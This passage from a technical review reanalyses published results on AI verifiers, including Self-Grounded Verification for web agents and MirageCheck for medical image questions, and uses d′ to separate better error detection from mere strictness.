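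Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report the same problem. When the model wrote and applied the criteria in a single request, it tailored them to what the agent had done, so the researchers wrote the criteria from the task alone.

The verifier doesn't have to write the description itself. Gemini did about as well with descriptions from Qwen3-VL or GPT-5 as with its own (the TNR was 70% with either model's descriptions). Combining descriptions from three model families raised the TNR to 76%, with a TPR of 82%. Giving the verifier a web-search tool instead of a description lowered its TNR to 44%.

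### How much of the gain is strictness

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most in the pooled results. Its TNR rose from 40% to 65% and its accuracy from 60% to 74%, while its TPR fell from 96% to 92%. TPR fell for 13 of the 14 verifiers, although the table's caption describes improvement on all metrics for all models. On the web tasks alone, these drops ranged from 2 to 10 points.

The next table shows six of the verifiers on the web tasks, with d′ calculated from the reported rates.

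| Verifier | TPR | TPR with SGV | TNR | TNR with SGV | d′ | d′ with SGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 91% | 84% | 26% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 84% | 47% | 71% | 1.21 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94% | 84% | 31% | 62% | 1.06 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 86% | 52% | 71% | 1.23 | 1.63 |
| o1 (T) | 80% | 83% | 62% | 73% | 1.15 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 (T) | 83% | 81% | 71% | 81% | 1.51 | 1.76 |

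Self-Grounded Verification (SGV) seems to have made the verifiers both stricter and better at telling successes from failures. Across all 14 verifiers, d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, rose by an average of 0.26, and c, which measures strictness, rose by 0.32. The share of the TNR gain due to strictness varied by model. If GPT-4.1 Mini had only become stricter, lowering its TPR to 84% would have raised its TNR to about 53%, so strictness accounts for roughly 22 of the 31 points its TNR gained. Strictness accounts for about 11 of 24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only about 4 of 19 for GPT-4.1. The clearest evidence of better discrimination comes from o1, because both its TPR and its TNR improved.

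This division relies on the equal-variance assumption. If the ROC slope on the z scale were 0.7, strictness alone would explain all of GPT-4.1 Mini's gain. For the same to be true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope would have to be below 0.46, which is lower than any that Cacioli measured.

Another experiment in the paper separates the two effects more directly. Andrade and colleagues collected eight verdicts from Gemini on each web attempt. They used 605 labelled attempts to choose how many "success" verdicts an attempt needed to pass, then tested that threshold on the other 305.

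| Rule | TPR | TNR | Youden's J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 92% | 41% | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Most common of eight | 93% | 40% | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| Eight verdicts, chosen threshold | 77% | 68% | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| One verdict with SGV | 84% | 71% | 0.55 | 1.55 |
| Eight verdicts with SGV, chosen threshold | 79% | 78% | 0.57 | 1.58 |

Choosing a stricter threshold raised the TNR by 27 points but left d′ almost unchanged. A single verdict with SGV had a higher TPR and a higher TNR than the recalibrated votes, and strictness alone would not raise both. Better discrimination is also supported by the reported area under the ROC curve for the eight-verdict scores, which rose from 0.73–0.75 without SGV to 0.83 with it.

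Andrade and colleagues attribute some of the lost TPR to lenient scripts. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, a script may pass the attempt, whereas SGV rejects it because the agent never compared prices. If the user only wanted the cheapest item, the rejection is wrong. A description of how people usually do a task may encourage this kind of mistake, because it draws attention to the method as well as the result. Rosset and colleagues avoid confusing the two by scoring the agent's execution separately from the outcome.

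### Stricter judges and better evidence

A model's leniency also depends on the judging system that uses it. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) describes WebJudge, which first identifies a task's key requirements and then selects relevant screenshots. With o4-mini, WebJudge accepted only 51.9% of the successful VisualWebArena attempts that Lù and colleagues had collected. Its precision of 74.5% implies that it rejected about 93% of the failures, which gives a d′ of 1.51. In Andrade and colleagues' test, o4-mini had a similar d′ of 1.45, but it accepted 89% of successes and rejected 59% of failures. The two tests used different attempts, so the similarity in d′ may be partly a coincidence, but the difference in strictness is large.

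Rosset and colleagues found that a newer model can make a lenient judge strict. They tested the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark on 140 human-labeled attempts. With GPT-4o, it accepted 76% of successes and rejected 55% of failures. With GPT-5.2, it accepted 56% of successes and rejected 90% of failures. It also became better at telling successes from failures, as measured by d′, which rose from 0.83 to 1.43. Switching another judge, WebJudge, from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the share of failures it rejected from 78% to 93% but cut the share of successes it accepted from 67% to 43%. Its d′ changed little, from 1.21 to 1.30.

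Rosset and colleagues' own system, the Universal Verifier, matches each criterion with the screenshots most relevant to it. Using GPT-5.2, it accepted 68% of successes and rejected 99% of failures on the same attempts. On a second set of 106 attempts, it accepted 69% of successes and rejected 92% of failures, but the acceptance rate is based on only about 18 successes.

A judge with a neutral threshold can still make mistakes when the evidence is poor. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a judge using Gemini 3 Flash accepted 75.0% of successful OSWorld attempts and 27.9% of failed ones, so its threshold was nearly neutral (c close to zero). The screenshots may not show, for example, whether the agent saved a file.

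VeriCUA, an alternative verifier, can open files, query databases and take new screenshots after the agent has stopped. On Android tasks, it raised the TPR from 69.7% to 87.9% and the TNR from 84.6% to 92.3%, so it was clearly better, not just stricter. On OSWorld, the TNR rose from 72.1% to 86.1%, but the TPR fell to 71.3%. VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld attempts, and this comparison counts those as rejections.

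### What false acceptance costs an agent

Andrade and colleagues also used verifiers to supervise the web agent while it worked. When the agent reported that it had finished, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the attempt. If the verifier found the task incomplete, it wrote feedback and the agent continued.

The agent completed 45% of the tasks alone, 46% with an ordinary verifier and 54% with SGV. The ordinary verifier wrongly accepted the agent's work on 30% of all tasks, more than half of the tasks the agent failed. On those tasks, the agent stopped with no indication that anything was wrong. With SGV, the verifier's corrections turned failures into successes on about 10% of all tasks.

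False rejections did much less damage. SGV wrongly rejected a successful attempt on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in the end on most of these (6.6% of all tasks) and failed on the rest (0.8%). The main drawback was extra computation, since the agent and verifier together used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone. A strict verifier would do more damage on tasks where continuing after a success could cause harm, for instance by buying an item twice or deleting a file.

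The 8-point advantage over the ordinary verifier may also reflect better feedback. Rejecting attempts at random and asking the agent to continue would show how much of the gain comes from trying again.

In a simulated robot task that required inserting a hook into a base and hanging a tool on it, an ordinary verifier lowered the success rate from 24% to 16%, while SGV raised it to 32%. Each condition had only 50 attempts, so the differences could be due to chance.

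## Repairing medical self-checks: better detection or more rejection

In the November version of *Verification Mirage*, Jin and colleagues also tried to stop the six small models in their medical audit from accepting so many of their own wrong answers. Two natural remedies are to make the verifier rely more on the image and to keep the proposed answer from swaying it.

### Relying more on the image

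Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar other image in the same dataset, usually from the same type of question, and asked for a new verdict on the same answer. After the swap, 66.4% of false acceptances persisted, compared with 70.4% of true acceptances. If false acceptances came from ignoring the image, they should have persisted more often than true ones.

About a third of the verdicts changed, so the models did use the image. But the changes say little about which answers were wrong. A developer who revoked every acceptance that the swap overturned would remove 33.6% of the false acceptances and 29.6% of the true ones, which is only slightly better than revoking at random. (The swap is a loose test, because a similar image may show the same finding.)

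A more direct test used SLAKE, a dataset with boxes around the relevant parts of its images. Marking the relevant region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.6 points and of right answers by 6.4 points. Cropping the image to that region lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 13.7 points and of right answers by 23.8 points. With only 194 cases, neither intervention had a statistically significant effect on how well the models distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

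CausalLens and ClearSight, two published methods that strengthen a model's use of the image, mostly made the verifiers stricter. Averaged over the five datasets, they raised the TNR from 27.1% to 36.0% and 36.8%, respectively, but lowered the TPR from 84.0% to 74.1% and 72.9%. Both methods slightly reduced balanced accuracy.

### Solving the question again

The other remedy is to hide the proposed answer, have the model solve the question again and compare the two answers. When the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Among 1,503 wrong answers examined more closely, only 8.3% of the new answers were right. Even on questions with two possible answers, the models fixed only 13.9% of the errors, while random guessing would fix half.

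As a verifier, this method accepted 89.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 72.9% for simply asking for a verdict.

Having a model solve a question again can't expose an error it makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 more answers, sampled with some randomness, all mean the same as the original wrong one. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

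One common detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of error. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones. A self-consistent error has no spread, so the detector rates it at least as safe as a right answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.63. A model's verdict on its answer can therefore contain some information that repeated solving lacks.

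A different model often avoids the error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This figure isn't comparable to the much higher overlap Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice leaderboards, because here an error counted as shared only if Llama repeated it in every sample, there was no short list of options to choose from, and Llama was five times as large as Qwen.

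Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's activations as it processed the first model's answer. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activations had an AUROC of 0.83. Probes on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both reached 0.87, so model size mattered more than model family in this comparison.

Extended reasoning makes a model's errors more repetitive. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, eight times per question, on five benchmarks. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agree:

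C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times that wrong answer a occurs. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are the same, C is 6/12, or 0.5.

C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. With reasoning, the model errs on fewer and harder questions, which could have produced the difference. But C was still higher in all nine comparisons that used only questions on which both modes had made at least two errors.

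When a model checks a wrong answer by solving the question again, the chance that it approves the answer is C times the chance that its second attempt is also wrong. Reasoning raises C but makes a wrong second attempt less likely. With reasoning, the share of questions that the models got wrong more often than right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, counting ties as right. A reasoning model therefore makes fewer errors, but solving again is a worse way to find the ones that remain.

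### Checking without solving again

A verifier can also check an answer without repeating the solution, for example by substituting a number back into an equation. *S²R* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) compared this "confirmative" checking with re-solving the problem, testing both on the models' own answers to MATH500 problems. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Kind of check | TPR | TNR | d′ |
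|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Re-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Confirmative | 77.3% | 78.2% | 1.53 |
| Qwen2-7B | Re-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% | 1.75 |
| Qwen2-7B | Confirmative | 76.2% | 70.1% | 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Re-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% | 1.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Confirmative | 82.8% | 68.0% | 1.42 |

Ma and colleagues preferred confirmative checks because re-solving tended to label answers "correct". The confirmative checks caught more errors, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and for Qwen2-7B they were clearly worse. A stricter threshold for re-solving would have worked at least as well.

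The table covers only each model's first answer. Across all attempts, the confirmative checks were 58% to 66% accurate, lower than both the TPR and the TNR for first answers in every model. The checks must therefore have been much less reliable on later attempts.

*SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model that answers questions about images. It compares deriving the answer directly with proof by contradiction, which assumes a claim and looks for something that conflicts with it. Direct derivation was more accurate overall but tended to confirm answers, while contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. The paper doesn't give the TPR and TNR for each strategy, so the better balance may again come only from rejecting more answers.

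They then trained the model on a random mixture of the two strategies. The share of its errors that it caught (the TNR) rose from 48.2% to 69.2%, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 39.9% to 69.2%. Accuracy lies between the TPR and the TNR, so if both figures cover the same verdicts, the TPR was below 39.9% before training and about 69% afterwards. That is a real improvement in discrimination, but it can't be attributed to contradiction alone because the training mixed both strategies. Accuracy before training was worse than guessing, perhaps because the model often gave no usable verdict.

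### How MirageCheck works

Jin and colleagues' narrower method, MirageCheck, reduces the disagreement between two answers to one visible detail and uses that detail to choose between them. It rechecks only answers that the verifier has accepted, and it uses the same model for every step, each time with a fresh context.

Suppose the question is what abnormality an upright chest X-ray shows. The model answered "collapsed lung", and the verifier accepted this. The model first answers the question again without seeing its earlier answer, and this time says "fluid around the lung". MirageCheck then has three stages:

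1. **Contrast.** The model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them. Escaped air looks dark on an X-ray and fluid looks white, so it might ask whether the area beside the lung is dark or white.
2. **Measure.** The model sees the image and this question, but neither answer. It reports that the area is white.
3. **Bind.** The model sees the report and the two answers in random order, without being told which came first, and picks the one that the report supports. It picks "fluid around the lung", so MirageCheck revokes the acceptance.

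The second answer only helps to define the test. Just counting it as a vote against the first answer left accuracy unchanged at 63.0% on two of the datasets.

Making the model choose between two answers also prevents it from approving both. Jin and colleagues paired each of 255 answers that Phi-4 had accepted with a different answer to the same question, and asked the model to judge both. Phi-4 accepted both in 73% of the pairs. When one answer was "yes" and the other "no", it accepted both in 63 of 68 pairs.

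The method still depends on the model using the evidence correctly. In one experiment, five models judged claims about whether the centre of a box was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave the right verdict 48.3% of the time with no extra information, 57.3% with the coordinate that settled the question, and 44.3% with an irrelevant coordinate. The relevant coordinate helped, but the models still failed more than 40% of the time when they only had to compare two numbers.

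### Separating detection from strictness

MirageCheck can only turn acceptances into rejections, so it can never raise the TPR. Its value depends on how many right answers it rejects for the errors it catches. The next table gives both rates, derived from the balanced accuracy and false acceptance rate reported for each dataset. The d′ values are calculated from rates averaged over six models with very different thresholds, so they are only a rough guide.

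| Dataset | TPR | TPR with MirageCheck | TNR | TNR with MirageCheck | d′ | d′ with MirageCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 80.7% | 56.5% | 26.2% | 67.6% | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| VQA-RAD | 84.3% | 69.6% | 26.5% | 57.7% | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| PMC-VQA | 87.0% | 66.5% | 27.1% | 64.0% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SLAKE | 87.6% | 71.7% | 31.8% | 55.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| MedXpert-QA | 80.1% | 45.7% | 23.9% | 57.8% | 0.14 | 0.09 |

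On PathVQA, MirageCheck made the verifiers both stricter and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It revoked 56% of the false acceptances but only 30% of the true ones. Under the equal-variance model, a stricter threshold alone, with the same loss of TPR, would have raised the TNR to about 53%. Strictness therefore accounts for about 26 of the 41 points gained in TNR, and better discrimination for the other 15.

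On MedXpert-QA, the TNR rose by 34 points, but balanced accuracy fell from 52.0% to 51.8%. MirageCheck revoked 45% of the false acceptances and 43% of the true ones, which is little better than revoking at random. The models' ordinary verdicts on these expert-level questions were also almost uninformative.

On SLAKE, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, but d′ hardly changed. A stricter threshold alone would have raised the true negative rate to about 54%, close to MirageCheck's 55.3%.

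When calculated from averages over the five datasets, d′ rose from 0.38 to 0.65 for Gemma-4 but only from 0.45 to 0.49 for Phi-4. It fell from 0.52 to 0.31 for HuatuoGPT, although HuatuoGPT's original value is sensitive to small changes in TPR because its TPR was 97%.

*Verification Mirage* gives two figures for how much MirageCheck lowers the mean false acceptance rate compared with Self-Grounded Verification, which has the model describe what it sees before it reads the proposed answer. The results by dataset show a drop of 19.4 points, from 58.9% to 39.5%. The abstract gives 14.6 points, which matches the averages in a separate table of results by model (59.4% and 44.8%). Both tables are supposed to average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so they should agree. The gain in balanced accuracy also differs, at 3.5 points in one table and 2.6 in the other. MirageCheck does better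 in both tables, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Controls for rejecting more

Jin and colleagues ran two further controls on PMC-VQA to see whether MirageCheck's gain came merely from rejecting more answers. One revoked acceptances at random, and the other revoked an acceptance whenever a new attempt at the question gave a different answer.

| Method | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | False acceptances revoked | True acceptances revoked |
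|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verdict | 85.2% | 27.5% | 56.4% | – | – |
| Random revocation | 76.9% | 33.7% | 55.3% | 9% | 10% |
| Revocation after a different new answer | 81.3% | 35.1% | 58.2% | 11% | 5% |
| MirageCheck | 68.6% | 59.7% | 64.2% | 44% | 19% |

Jin and colleagues describe the random control as having the same rejection budget as MirageCheck. By the reported rates, though, it revoked only about 9% of acceptances, while MirageCheck revoked between 19% and 44%, depending on whether the answer was right. A properly matched control would have had an even lower balanced accuracy, of about 54% to 55%, because revoking a share r of all acceptances at random multiplies Youden's J by 1 − r.

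For the same reason, beating random revocation proves little. A fairer baseline is a stricter threshold, which first rejects the answers the verifier was least sure about. At MirageCheck's TPR of 68.6%, the equal-variance model predicts a TNR of about 49% from strictness alone. MirageCheck reached 59.7%, so it does seem to improve detection on this dataset. The verifiers stated a confidence with every verdict, so Jin and colleagues could test this directly by rejecting the least confident acceptances until the TPR matched MirageCheck's.

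The control based on new answers revoked only 11% of false acceptances because the models kept repeating their errors. MirageCheck revoked 44%, so many of the errors it caught must be ones the simpler control would have confirmed. This is hard to explain, because MirageCheck also gets its rival answer by solving the question again. The published protocol doesn't explain what the Contrast stage compares when the second answer is the same as the first.

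MirageCheck makes about nine requests to the model for each answer, so another control gave ordinary verification nine votes, on MedXpert-QA and PMC-VQA. MirageCheck accepted 75.2% of right answers and rejected 44.2% of wrong ones, compared with 89.2% and 24.1% for the vote. Those rates give almost the same d′, 0.54 and 0.53, so in this comparison MirageCheck was stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is weak evidence because half the questions came from the dataset on which MirageCheck had failed, and fewer than half the cases had usable verdicts from every method compared. The vote was also a weak comparison because the models ran at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, so nine votes would mostly repeat one verdict.

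Removing any one stage lowered balanced accuracy on a subset of PathVQA, from 58.3% with all three to 53.5% without Contrast, 54.6% without Measure and 45.4% without Bind. Hiding the answers mattered less. When the model could see both answers during Measure, the false acceptance rate rose by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.6). Showing the model during Bind which answer was the original had no clear effect.

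### Five rounds of correction

Jin and colleagues also used the verifiers to guide correction. After each answer, the model received the verifier's verdict and explanation and could answer again, for up to five rounds.

With ordinary verification, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop was less accurate than keeping the first answer.

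With MirageCheck, final accuracy was 41.3%. It prevented the accuracy loss caused by ordinary verification, but five rounds of checking barely improved on the first answer. Nearly half of its 2.7-point advantage over ordinary verification comes from two of the 30 combinations, Qwen3-VL and Phi-4 on VQA-RAD, where ordinary feedback reduced accuracy unusually sharply.

Better verdicts could not have improved the results of this loop much more. When the models retried questions they had gotten wrong, they were right only 8.3% of the time. A perfect verifier would flag every wrong answer, but the models would still have to find the right one.

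Jin and colleagues report that 42.7% of initially wrong answers received at least one false acceptance during the five rounds with MirageCheck, down from 87.7% with ordinary verification. Like the TNR, this measure improves when the verifier rejects more answers, whether or not it is better at detecting errors. They do not report the share of answers that ended up wrong and accepted.

Some of these figures also conflict with the main results. In a single check, Phi-4 with MirageCheck accepted 37.6% of its wrong answers on average. The share with at least one false acceptance over five rounds should be at least as high, because the rounds start from the same answers, but it was between 0.8% and 2.9% on every dataset. The loop must have used a much stricter version of the check or counted missing verdicts as rejections. For MedGemma, by contrast, MirageCheck increased the share on three of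 the five datasets.

MirageCheck looks more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. If 41.2% of answers are right, the average rates by dataset imply that 44.7% of the answers ordinary verification accepts would be right, compared with 52.4% of those MirageCheck accepts. With MirageCheck, the system would answer about 49% of the questions instead of 77%, and nearly half of those answers would still be wrong.
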